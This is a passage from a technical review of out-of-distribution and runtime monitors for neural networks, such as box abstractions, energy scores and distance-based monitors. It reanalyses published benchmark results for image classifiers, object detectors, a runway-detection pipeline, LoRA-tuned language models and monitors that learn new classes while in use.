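| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Box | ODIN | Reconstruction |
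|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | Belgian road signs | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| German road signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 in heavy fog | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| German road signs | the same in heavy fog | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| German road signs | the same in heavy snow | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Ferreira and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors over all the test sets. They concluded that the monitors were about as accurate as guessing and did not inspire enough confidence for safety-critical use. The monitors also rejected many correct answers. On familiar road signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 with boxes and 0.50 with ODIN.

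One important strength of the experiment is that Ferreira's team tuned every monitor only on familiar data, because an engineer can't know in advance which novelties will turn up. They note that this made the task much harder.

However, this was not a fair test of boxes. It reduced the 128 neuron values to two before drawing the boxes, which probably made the accepted region much too loose. Henzinger's team had used two dimensions only for illustration.

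The published error rates are also hard to interpret. In the CIFAR-10 fog test, the box monitor classified nearly every image the same way. Ferreira's team say it had too many false positives, but they report a precision of 14 percent. More than 80 percent of the test images were foggy, so a monitor that warned about every image would have had a precision above 80 percent. The monitor may have accepted every image instead. The MCC is safer to use because it is the same whichever class counts as positive.

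### Nineteen monitors in one tool

*Monitizer* can compare monitors as well as tune them, and it includes nine datasets and 15 networks for the comparisons. Its developers took most of its 19 monitors from machine learning and added boxes and Gaussian intervals from formal methods. They compared AUROCs on a small MNIST network but left out boxes because the box monitor has no single threshold to vary. They could have set a threshold on the factor by which the boxes must grow to include the new vector, or on the number of bounds the vector violates.

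Several of the published AUROCs are far below 50 percent, probably because the score had the wrong sign. For CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax confidence scored 78 percent and entropy 22. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, so the two should nearly agree, and 22 is 100 minus 78. The Gaussian monitor scored 6 percent on the same photographs. In another experiment with the tool, the Gaussian monitor detected 99 percent of them while accepting 71 percent of the digits, which implies an AUROC of at least 70. The next table therefore shows 100 minus the published value for the Gaussian and nearest-neighbour detectors.

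| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour (reversed) | Gaussian intervals (reversed) | Mahalanobis, on GPU | Mahalanobis, on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 78 | 75 | 98 | 94 | 100 | 46 |
| House numbers | 89 | 91 | 91 | 94 | 98 | 55 |
| Clothing | 81 | 78 | 90 | 86 | 97 | 54 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 98 | 53 |
| Rotated digits | 62 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 69 | 52 |
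| Digits with Gaussian noise | 61 | 65 | 52 | 52 | 62 | 55 |

If this reading is right, Gaussian intervals outperformed softmax and energy on all four kinds of new content but did worse than both on rotated and noisy digits. This is indirect evidence for monitoring neuron ranges, though it comes from a single small network.

The Mahalanobis distance performed best on a graphics processor but close to guessing on an ordinary processor. The developers traced this to rounding differences of about one in a million, which greatly changed the estimated covariance matrix. This probably affected the score because the features hardly vary in some directions, so inverting the matrix magnifies tiny errors. The Mahalanobis distance shouldn't be ranked first, because its performance depends on the type of processor.

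A second experiment did include boxes. In it, the tool searched randomly for settings that would flag CIFAR-10 photographs as novel while accepting at least 70 percent of the digits.

| Monitor | False alarms on digits | Photographs caught | Japanese characters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 15% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 31% |
| Gaussian intervals | 29% | 99% | 91% |

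A monitor that warned about 30 percent of all images at random would have met the condition and caught 30 percent of the photographs. Three of the four monitors did worse than this, so the search evidently failed to find good settings for them. The box monitor's result is especially odd because it warned about familiar digits more often than about photographs. When the developers tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except for inverted ones.

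The box monitor ran out of memory on CIFAR-10. Boxes take up very little memory, so the failure must come from how the tool builds them.

### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Current papers mostly use the OpenOOD benchmark, which separates "near" novelties, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones, such as pictures of textures. In 2025, Zöngür and colleagues published results for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. The last column shows the share of near novelties that each detector misses when it accepts 95 percent of familiar images.

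| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near novelties missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 66% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 69% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 90.9% | 73% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 60% |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.2% | 97.0% | 53% |

The most successful detectors in this comparison adjust the hidden values before computing the energy. SCALE multiplies them by a factor that depends on the input. ActSub, by Zöngür's team, scales them only along the directions that strongly influence the output. It also compares the input with training images along the remaining directions, and combines the two results. Even ActSub misses more than half of the near novelties at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

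The comparison doesn't include monitors that use boxes or on/off patterns. The most similar method it includes is SHE, which stores a pattern for each class and measures how well a new input matches it. SHE did worse than softmax on near novelties and better on far ones. In 2023, the on/off detector by Olber and colleagues did better on average than the other detectors in their own experiments, and Cheng and colleagues called the approach state of the art. It is unclear how it would compare with SCALE or ActSub.

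Boxes reached OpenOOD in March 2026, when Yahiaoui and colleagues published their graded version, which counts violated bounds. They used ResNet-18 networks and compared several variants by AUROC:

| What the boxes enclose | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 90.0% | 92.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| Last hidden layer and later convolutional layers (default) | 90.7% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
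| Fraction of positions at which each channel is active | 90.2% | 95.8% | 72.1% | 87.2% |

Adding convolutional layers to the monitor improved detection of far novelties but worsened detection of near ones on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui's team explain that near novelties share low-level details such as edges and textures with the known images, so bounds on these details mostly add noise.

Another version of the method counts the violations for every class, not just the predicted one, and averages the counts, weighted by the softmax probabilities. The score therefore reflects the network's confidence as well as its hidden values. For example, if "cat" has a probability of 60 percent and 2 violations, and "dog" has 40 percent and 12 violations, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.

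These AUROCs show that boxes can work on larger networks than the early ones. They can't be compared with the ImageNet results above because the network and the images differ. They also don't show how the original monitor would perform, because the graded version uses many more clusters and tolerates some violations. The variant on the last hidden layer is the closest to the original. No one seems to have published results for the original yes-or-no box monitor on OpenOOD.

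### Why the rankings disagree

Detectors rank differently on easy tests, where the novelties are far from the training data, and hard tests, where they are near. The detector ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. In the comparison by Zöngür's team, it beat softmax by 7 points on far novelties but lost to it by 4 on near ones. Testing a digit classifier's monitor with clothing as the only novelty would therefore tend to favour methods like ViM, even if the real danger were an unfamiliar handwritten symbol. Results on one kind of far novelty don't carry over to other kinds either. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85 percent for pictures of textures but 42 percent for a set of scenes.

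Which detector ranks higher also depends on the measure. Averaged over four sets of novel images, energy had a slightly higher AUROC than nearest-neighbour distance, 86.2 compared with 85.0 percent. But when both accepted 95 percent of familiar images, energy missed 58 percent of the novelties and nearest-neighbour distance missed 54 percent. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use. A yes-or-no monitor has a single false-alarm rate, so the fairest comparison sets the other detector's threshold to give the same rate.

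Comparing monitors at different false-alarm rates can be badly misleading. *Monitizer* reports that Gaussian intervals did better than the other monitors on every kind of unfamiliar input in the experiment tuned on photographs. They flagged 28.6 percent of digits with Gaussian noise, while energy flagged 7.8 percent. But Gaussian intervals also flagged 28.9 percent of ordinary digits, so on this kind of noise they did no better than random warnings. Energy flagged only 3.3 percent of ordinary digits, so it weakly distinguished noisy digits from ordinary ones.

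Tuning on the kind of novelty used in the test also inflates results. Among the box variants, the one based only on active fractions was best for far novelties on CIFAR-10 and worst for near novelties on CIFAR-100. A researcher who picked the best variant separately for each column would report 95.8 and 79.6 percent, although no single variant achieves both. Tuning on separate images doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same source as the test images, because the monitor is still tuned to that kind of novelty.

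Finally, some test images labeled as novel show a class the network already knows. *Monitizer* gives the example of a German road sign with a truck on it, shown to a CIFAR-10 network. If the network answers "truck", it is arguably right, but a test that treats all road signs as novel would count a miss if the monitor raises no alarm. The paper also warns that CIFAR-100 is a suitable source of novel images for CIFAR-10 only if the two datasets share no classes.

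Even a few such images can matter when the best detectors have similar scores. If 10 percent of the novel images in a test actually show known classes, a perfect detector can't tell them from familiar ones and gets an AUROC of only 95 percent. In the ImageNet comparison, ActSub and SCALE differ by 0.4 points on far novelties, and mislabelling fewer than 1 percent of the novel images could shift a score by that much.

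## Do they work beyond small image classifiers?

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues expected their monitors to apply directly to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast object detectors. For each object it finds in an image, a detector returns a class, a confidence and a frame, which is the rectangle around the object that most papers call a bounding box. "Box" here still means a set of bounds on neuron values.

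### One image, many decisions

An image classifier makes one decision per image, so its monitor checks one feature vector, but an object detector makes a separate decision for every bounding box, so its monitor needs a feature vector for each box. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, while YOLO does both in one pass. With either design, the monitor can read the hidden values for each box and look up the record for that box's class.

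An object detector makes many decisions per image, which gives a monitor more chances to raise false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on BDD100K, a collection of street scenes. It drew nearly 200,000 bounding boxes in 10,000 test images, or about 20 per image. A monitor that wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar objects, the usual setting in benchmarks, would raise about one false alarm per image, or about ten per second in a car that processes 10 images per second.

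A detector also has to determine whether an object is present. In training, it learns to treat everything outside the labelled objects as background. If it classifies an unfamiliar object as background, it draws no frame around it, and the monitor has nothing to check. The detector could miss a crate lying on the road this way, with no warning from the monitor.

The opposite error is to label an unfamiliar object or background as a known object, which He et al. call a hallucination. A falsely detected pedestrian, for example, could make a car brake hard for no reason. Monitors for object detectors mostly target this error because the detector has produced a bounding box that the monitor can reject.

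### A union of boxes for each class

*BAM* (2024), short for "box abstraction monitors", applies box monitors to the object detector Faster R-CNN. It clusters feature vectors and draws boxes around the clusters as for a classifier, but uses one vector per object instead of one per image. At runtime, it relabels an object as unknown if its vector lies outside every box of the predicted class.

*BAM* leaves the detector unchanged. Its main competitor at the time, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022), retrains the detector with artificial outliers. *BAM* reports considerably better detection of novel objects than earlier methods, including VOS.

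The time the monitor adds depends on the number of boxes. With the monitor, the time per image rose from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds (0.7 percent) on the driving dataset KITTI, and from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds (10.5 percent) on BDD100K, where the class "car" alone had 7,000 boxes. The paper's introduction gives 1.65 percent, which matches neither increase. Even the larger increase is tolerable for many uses, but 7,000 boxes for one class are no longer the compact summary that made boxes attractive for digits.

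### Known objects among the novelties

Tests of *BAM* and most of its competitors take their novel objects from image collections that the VOS researchers assembled. These images are supposed to contain no objects of known classes, so the tests count every detection in them as a hallucination. The *BAM* team later checked this assumption by running a second detector, which recognises over 500 categories, on the 1,852 test images from the OpenImages collection.

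It found 220 objects of known classes in 104 of the images. These objects made up about 13 percent of all the objects the detectors under test found there. If a detector correctly frames a car in one of these images and the monitor correctly accepts it, the test counts this as a miss.

Suppose a monitor misses 40 percent of novel objects and accepts 95 percent of known ones. If 13 percent of the objects counted as novel are actually known, the measured miss rate is 0.87 × 40 + 0.13 × 95, or about 47 percent. A monitor that caught every novel object but accepted known ones at the same rate would still appear to miss about 12 percent.

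He and colleagues measured the effect by leaving out the affected images. With the monitor set to accept 95 percent of familiar objects, the miss rate fell by 9.9 percentage points for a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 5.6 points for one trained on BDD100K. Earlier scores therefore understated how well the monitors worked. The flaw lowers the scores of good monitors more than those of poor ones, because a poor monitor would have accepted most of these objects anyway.

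The familiar images have the reverse problem. In the PASCAL-VOC test images, the second detector found 746 objects of unknown classes, such as penguins and camels, alongside 12,648 known ones. The test treats every frame in these images as familiar and sets the warning threshold so that the monitor flags 5 percent of them. But unknown objects make up 5.6 percent of the total. If the detector framed every object, a monitor that correctly flagged all the unknown ones would exceed the 5 percent limit, and meeting it would require a looser threshold.

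He and colleagues also propose leaving out unusual objects of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This lowered the box monitor's miss rate on PASCAL-VOC from 53 to 45 percent. The higher figure is more realistic because a system in service will meet some of these objects. Correcting wrong labels, by contrast, makes the test more accurate.

### Retraining the detector removes more errors

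A monitor can only reject a hallucination after the detector has produced it. He and colleagues also tried to prevent hallucinations by training the detector further. They collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and trained the detector to treat these objects as background.

They then counted hallucinations on two new test sets of 1,000 images each. The "near" set contains objects similar to the known classes, and the "far" set contains very different objects or no recognisable object. The monitor in this comparison used the distance to the nearest training vectors rather than boxes.

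| Known classes | Test set | Original detector | With monitor | After retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL-VOC | far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K | near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K | far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

Retraining alone removed more hallucinations than the monitor alone in every row, and it lowered the BDD100K detector's accuracy on known objects by only about one percentage point. Combining the two worked best. The last column makes the results look slightly better than they are because it uses a threshold chosen after removing the unusual familiar objects. With those objects included, the published miss rates imply 185, 79, 93 and 57 remaining hallucinations.

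*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), the journal version of this work, concludes that better scores and thresholds bring only incremental gains. The results support this for the monitors tested. But retraining gives up a practical advantage of activation monitors, which engineers can add to a finished network without changing its behaviour or testing it again.

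The same experiments compare boxes with other monitors. The table shows the share of hallucinations each monitor missed when it accepted 95 percent of familiar objects. RT-DETR is a transformer-based detector. Both it and the YOLO detector in the last two rows had received the additional training.

| Detector | Known classes | Test set | Boxes | Nearest neighbour | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
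| YOLO | PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 53% | 54% | 72% |
| RT-DETR | PASCAL-VOC | near | 39% | 40% | 70% |
| RT-DETR | PASCAL-VOC | far | 50% | 49% | 68% |
| YOLO | BDD100K | near | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| YOLO | BDD100K | far | 75% | 67% | 81% |

Boxes clearly beat softmax confidence in all but the last two rows, where the gap is smaller. They were about as good as nearest-neighbour distance on PASCAL-VOC and worse on BDD100K, though the BDD100K samples are small. In the "near" row, boxes missed 104 of 133 hallucinations and nearest-neighbour distance missed 93.

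He et al. chose the nearest-neighbour monitor over their own boxes for the combined system. The monitor took 0.3 milliseconds per object and 4 megabytes of memory, so boxes would save little time or memory here.

Some hallucinations remained despite both the retraining and the monitor. The PASCAL-VOC detector labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on green grass as a bird, and a clothed bear sculpture as a person. It probably mistook the monkey for a bird because it had learned to associate green backgrounds with birds.

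### Comparing objects of the same size

When an object detector is deployed, objects of the same kind appear in its images at many sizes, and those at the edge are often cut off. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows that this variation can hide much of the difference between familiar and novel objects.

Their artificial example has equal numbers of small and large objects. Familiar small objects have an average distance of 10 from the training data and familiar large ones an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Novel objects of either size lie 2 units farther out. A single threshold for both sizes flags small familiar objects and misses large novel ones. The AUROC is 71 percent, but it rises to 92 percent if each object is compared only with others of its size.

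Their detector, PLUM, applies this idea to Faster R-CNN:

1. Average the 2,048 channels of the last backbone stage over the area inside the frame. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts general features from the image.
2. Scale the resulting vector to length 1 and compute its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average.
3. Adjust the distance for the exact size of the frame.
4. Rank the result among familiar objects in the same one of eight groups, defined by four size levels and by whether the frame touches the edge of the image.
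5. Warn if the object ranks among the most unusual 5 percent of its group.

In one image, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96 percent confidence. PLUM flagged it because only about 0.2 percent of familiar objects in its group were as unusual.

Without the groups, a 5 percent false-alarm rate is only an average. On BDD100K, the actual rate ranged from 0 to 36.6 percent across groups. PLUM narrowed the range to 2.6–5.8 percent. If familiar objects in operation were exchangeable with the reference objects, the rate could not exceed 5 percent in any group. But PLUM takes its reference objects from the training images, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply, for the same reason that the limit on false alarms for boxes doesn't.

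The next table gives the share of novel objects missed on the VOS benchmark, again when the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar objects. Each column heading names the known classes, then the source of the novel images. SAFE trains a small additional network on hidden values from the backbone.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
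| Softmax | 72% | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 61% | 43% | 39% |
| VOS | 46% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| SAFE | 51% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 44% | 29% | 24% | 14% |

PLUM had the highest AUROC in all four columns, between 91.5 and 97.5 percent. The comparison leaves out *BAM* and methods that use a large external model trained on images and text, such as *UNI-OOD*. The miss rates in the YOLO experiments come from other detectors and mostly from other images, so they can't replace the missing *BAM* results.

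Part of PLUM's success on OpenImages came from detecting that the photographs were from a different collection. Lee and colleagues placed frames of the same sizes on empty background, where a score that depends only on the object should do no better than guessing. With PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data, PLUM still separated OpenImages backgrounds from familiar ones with an AUROC of 73.5 percent.

The choice of layer mattered even more than the groups. On PASCAL-VOC, the AUROC was 93.0 percent at the last backbone stage, 65.0 percent at the second of the two fully connected layers that follow, and 76.9 percent at the raw class outputs. This fits the earlier point that late layers can lose what makes an input novel. That loss would affect monitors that use boxes as well as those that use distances.

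A box monitor could use the same grouping, with separate boxes for small and large objects, but each box would then be built from less data.

### Selecting the car in front

The highway system that Cheng and colleagues monitored in 2018 has three parts. One finds vehicles, another finds lanes, and the third, a neural network, combines their results to select the car in front. The monitor covers only this network, a classifier that takes the lane information and the frames of the vehicles as input and outputs either the number of a vehicle or a special class meaning that no car is in front.

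This arrangement avoids many decisions per image because the system selects at most one car. It also changes what counts as novel. Ordinary cars in an unusual arrangement could trigger a warning, but an unusual truck would not if its frame had a normal size and position. If the first part overlooks a vehicle, the selector never receives its frame, and the remaining vehicles may form a familiar pattern.

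The paper doesn't report how many errors or novelties the monitor detected in this case. The case is evidence that a monitor can fit into a driving system, but not that the monitor made the system safer.

### Finding the runway

The 2026 landing study by Dario and colleagues measures the effect on a complete chain of monitors. The task is to find the runway in an image taken during the approach, so there is only one class and exactly one runway per image. They trained a small YOLO network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The 2,212 test images show 79 other runways. Keeping the runways separate matters because images of the same runway are so similar that including them in both training and testing would inflate the results.

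The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach, which covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. The second checks the image's general appearance, as described earlier. The network then looks for the runway, and a box monitor checks each frame's hidden values in the last layer before the output. Its boxes enclose clusters of values from correct detections only.

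Dario and colleagues use a strict standard, counting an answer as correct only if the overlap between the predicted frame and the true one is at least 70 percent of the area they cover together. The table gives shares of all test images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Boxes | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% |
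| Position and image check | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Position and boxes | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Adding the box monitor to the position monitor removed as many wrong answers as adding the image check and rejected fewer correct ones, so the box monitor was the better second check on normal images. But even with all three monitors, about one answer in ten was wrong and still accepted.

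The design also limits what the boxes can catch. The network's precision of 86.9 percent and recall of 78.1 percent imply about 0.9 frames per image, so at least a tenth of the images had no frame. These images account for about half of the network's errors. Every valid image contains a runway, so the system could catch these errors with a simple rule that treats an empty result as a warning.

The box monitor did worse than chance under strong blur, as it did under strong noise. With blur, it rejected 21 percent of the wrong answers and 40 percent of the correct ones. On very bright images it did better than chance, rejecting 34 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the correct ones.

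The study used synthetic images and treated each one separately. A real approach produces a sequence of images, and checking them for consistency could reveal some errors that a single image does not.

### Language models

A language model's layers can have thousands of neurons. A box around one layer is easy to compute, but it needs a lot of data. For a single box on 4,096 neurons, the earlier limit on the false-alarm rate, 2d/(n + 1), falls to 1 percent only with 819,199 recorded vectors. The actual rate may be much lower, but the engineer would have to measure it.

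*LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to filter out questions beyond the competence of a language model fine-tuned for a particular field. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with little compute. It leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The monitor collects feature vectors from the LoRA layer for the fine-tuning data, clusters them and encloses the clusters in boxes.

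LoRA could also reduce the amount of data a monitor needs. If A has eight rows, Ax consists of eight numbers, however many neurons the layer has. A single box on those eight numbers would need only 1,599 vectors to meet the same 1 percent limit.

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow field also makes it easier to define which inputs are familiar. If a model is adapted to medical questions, the monitor can record the neuron values those questions produce, and a question about tax law may well produce values outside that record. Users ask a general chatbot about almost anything, so its record would have to cover nearly every subject and style. A set of boxes that accepts all of this may exclude very little, while a tighter set would flag many harmless but unusual requests.

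Language models also have no obvious counterpart to the predicted class. An image monitor compares an image classified as a car with recorded examples of cars, but a language model's next token could be any of thousands, and the same word can appear in very different contexts. Checking every token also increases the number of false alarms. If each token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, 39 percent of 500-token answers would contain at least one. Checking one vector per question avoids this, but it cannot detect a problem that arises only while the model writes its answer.

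Another way to monitor hidden values is to train a classifier on labelled examples of acceptable and harmful text. Such a classifier can flag a harmful request even when the subject is familiar. A box monitor needs no harmful examples, but it also has no information about harm. If a model's fine-tuning data contains many chemistry questions, a request for help with a poison may fall inside the boxes, while a harmless question about medieval poetry may fall outside.

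## Can a monitor learn new classes while in use?

The monitors described so far keep the same accepted region while in use. If a car's monitor has no record of scooters, it can at best warn about every scooter, and the network never learns to recognise one. In the 2021 conference paper *Into the Unknown*, Lukina and colleagues describe a system that sends each flagged input to a person for labelling and uses the labels to update both the monitor and a copy of the network. They published an extended version with Kueffner in 2023.

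### From a warning to a label

The system compares the person's label with the network's prediction:

| The input belongs to | The warning was | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| a class the network doesn't know | right | saves the input and learns the class once it has enough examples |
| a known class, but not the predicted one | right | saves the input and retrains if accuracy has fallen too far |
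| the predicted class | a false alarm | saves the input and may loosen the monitor |

The program learns a new class once its examples of that class number 5 percent of the average for known classes (300 examples for MNIST). It gives the copy of the network a new output layer that includes the class, then trains the copy on the original data and the newly labelled inputs. It also adds clusters for the new class to the monitor.

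The copy only assists the monitor, so an engineer who has tested the original network can keep using it unchanged. However, the original will still misclassify scooters.

### A distance instead of a yes or no

A box monitor only determines whether a vector is inside or outside. Lukina and colleagues replace this test with a distance, which also measures how far outside the vector is. They cluster each class's vectors with k-means, as for boxes. For a cluster with centre c, whose bounding box has radius rᵢ along axis i, the distance of a new vector p is

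d(p) = the largest value of |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ over all i.

If the class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest of their distances. It warns if this distance exceeds a threshold, which is initially 1.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the five vectors of class A have their centre at (0.012, 0.318), and the box around them has radii of 0.02 and 0.06. The new vector (0.03, 0.45) deviates from the centre by 0.9 radii for the first neuron and 2.2 for the second, so its distance is 2.2.

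The centre is the average of the vectors, which is usually not the middle of the box. So if the radius is half the width of the box, two of the five recorded vectors are more than 1 away from the centre: (0.04, 0.3) is 1.4 away and (0, 0.39) is 1.2 away. A distance monitor can then warn about its own training inputs, which a box monitor never does.

### How a false alarm raises the threshold

The system loosens the monitor after a false alarm if fewer than 90 percent of the warnings so far were right. It moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold of the predicted class from t to

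t + (d − t) × m / n,

where d is the distance of the input that caused the false alarm, m is the number of examples needed to learn a new class, and n is the number of examples of the predicted class collected so far.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the new distance is 1.6, and the system has n = 6,000 examples of the class. With m = 300, the new threshold is 1 + 0.6 × 300 / 6,000 = 1.03. The same input would still trigger a warning, because the fraction m/n limits how much a single outlier can raise the threshold.

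The fraction m/n does not protect a newly learned class in this way. With only 300 examples, m/n is 1, and one false alarm raises the threshold to 1.6. In a space with 40 axes, this makes the accepted region about 146 million times as large, compared with 3.3 times for a threshold of 1.03.

### Five datasets with half the classes missing

Lukina and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits. They first trained the network on about half of the classes, and the rest appeared at random in the stream of inputs. They limited label requests to 5 percent of the training images, or 10 percent for EMNIST.

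The experiment compared the distance monitor with a box monitor, a softmax threshold of 0.9, and random warnings. All four strategies could trigger retraining, but only the distance monitor could adjust its threshold. The table shows precision and, in brackets, the number of classes known at the end. A warning counts as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, even if the input belonged to a known class.

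| Dataset | Label requests allowed | Distance | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 81% (10) | 60% (10) | 71% (10) | 48% (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000 | 74% (9) | 54% (9) | 70% (10) | 50% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 75% (10) | 61% (10) | 53% (10) | 41% (10) |
| GTSRB | 1,960 | 67% (37) | 70% (38) | 75% (34) | 29% (25) |
| EMNIST | 11,280 | 81% (42) | 71% (47) | 69% (47) | 39% (47) |

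The distance monitor had the highest precision on every dataset except GTSRB, where softmax and boxes both had higher precision. The extended version explains that road signs share many features, so a new sign can lie close to the known ones once the network has learned most of the classes.

On EMNIST, the system with the distance monitor learned 42 classes, while the others learned all 47. The five unlearned classes kept novel inputs more common, which may explain part of the distance monitor's lead in precision. The comparison also omits the share of novel inputs that each monitor caught. A monitor that flagged only the most obvious ones could have high precision and still miss most novel inputs.

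The distance monitor requested the fewest labels on four of the five datasets, and its requests became rarer over time. With softmax, requests sometimes became more frequent, probably because the network was less confident about classes it had just learned. Requests can become rarer because the network has learned the new classes, but also because the threshold has become too loose.

### Accuracy and computing time

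The next table compares the adapted networks with networks trained on all the classes from the start. It also gives the average time for each update on a laptop processor.

| Dataset | Accuracy, adapted | Accuracy, all classes from the start | Retraining the network | Rebuilding the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 99% | 26 s | 59 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79% | 91% | 19 s | 45 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 79% | 257 s | 2,477 s |
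| GTSRB | 87% | 88% | 228 s | 194 s |
| EMNIST | 71% | 86% | 360 s | 347 s |

The low accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not surprising, because the system started to learn a new class after collecting only 50 examples, whereas the full training set has 5,000 per class. The original network correctly classified 83 percent of images from its five known classes, or about 42 percent of all images. Adaptation therefore improved accuracy, but it was still far below that of ordinary training.

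Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 monitor took 41 minutes, mostly because of kernel PCA, a non-linear version of principal component analysis. Lukina and colleagues conclude that the system can run in real time because updates average only milliseconds per input. But each update happens all at once, so a car that processes 10 images per second would have to rely on the old monitor for almost 25,000 images during those 41 minutes.

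### Correct labels and frequent novelties

The experiment assumes a labeller who is always right and immediately available. Lukina and colleagues note that people could label inputs in batches, which would only delay learning. They also note that in fields such as medical imaging, there may be nobody who can give the correct label. Wrong labels can do more damage than late ones. If the labeller mistakes a scooter for a car, the system treats a correct warning as a false alarm and may raise the threshold for cars.

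Novelties also made up about half of the inputs at the start of the experiment. In the earlier precision example, one input in a thousand was novel and the monitor raised false alarms on 5 percent of the rest. At those rates, collecting 300 examples of a new class would take at least 300,000 inputs, and people would have to label about 15,000 false alarms along the way.

Reaching the target of 90 percent precision would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent, so the system would raise its thresholds repeatedly. Both versions of the paper leave rare novelties to future work.

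### How relabelling can hide misses

The system requests labels only for flagged inputs, so it can measure its precision but not how many inputs it misses. Suppose inputs from a new class typically have a distance of 1.2 from the class that the network predicts for them. At a threshold of 1, they trigger warnings. But suppose the predicted class has 6,000 examples and causes repeated false alarms at a distance of 1.6. Each false alarm raises the threshold by about 5 percent of its remaining distance to 1.6, so after 14 of them the threshold is about 1.31. The monitor then accepts inputs from the new class, so nobody labels them and the system never learns the class.

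The problem would not show up in the system's estimate of the network's accuracy either, because that estimate also uses only flagged inputs. Average precision was below 90 percent on all five datasets, so the condition for loosening probably held much of the time. The update rule never lowers a threshold. The pseudocode builds a new monitor after each retraining, but the text describes resetting the threshold to 1 only for new classes. A larger region can also invalidate a safety proof that relied on the old region.

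In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) found a similar blind spot in a system that identifies household devices from their network traffic. Their detector compares 22 traffic features with the usual values for the predicted device, much as a box does with neuron activations. When a smart speaker's traffic changed in the summer of 2022, the F1 score for that device fell from 93.8 to 44.6 percent within a week. Retraining on the flagged traffic, which covered only part of the new behaviour, didn't help, and a week later the score was 38.9 percent.

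Over two years, labelling randomly chosen traffic gave an average F1 of 96.5 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for labelling flagged traffic. But the random strategy labelled 10.15 percent of the traffic instead of 2.66 percent, so some of the gain must come from the extra labels. When each strategy could label only 0.1 percent of the traffic, random labelling did only slightly better than labelling the traffic with the lowest classifier confidence, scoring 89.7 percent compared with 88.5 percent.

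### Training the network to form tighter clusters

The extended version of *Into the Unknown* keeps the same threshold rule and still requests labels only for flagged inputs. It tries to reduce misses by retraining the network so that vectors of the same class lie closer together. The engineer can then use a lower threshold without causing more false alarms. Lukina and colleagues do this by adding the monitor's distance to the quantity that training minimises:

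αβ × distance + (1 − α) × classification loss.

The factor β scales the distance to the same average size as the classification loss. The weight α depends on the network's accuracy. If the engineer sets a minimum accuracy of 90 percent, α is 0.9 at 100 percent accuracy, 0.68 at 95 percent, and 0 at 90 percent or below. Training therefore shifts back toward classification whenever accuracy drops.

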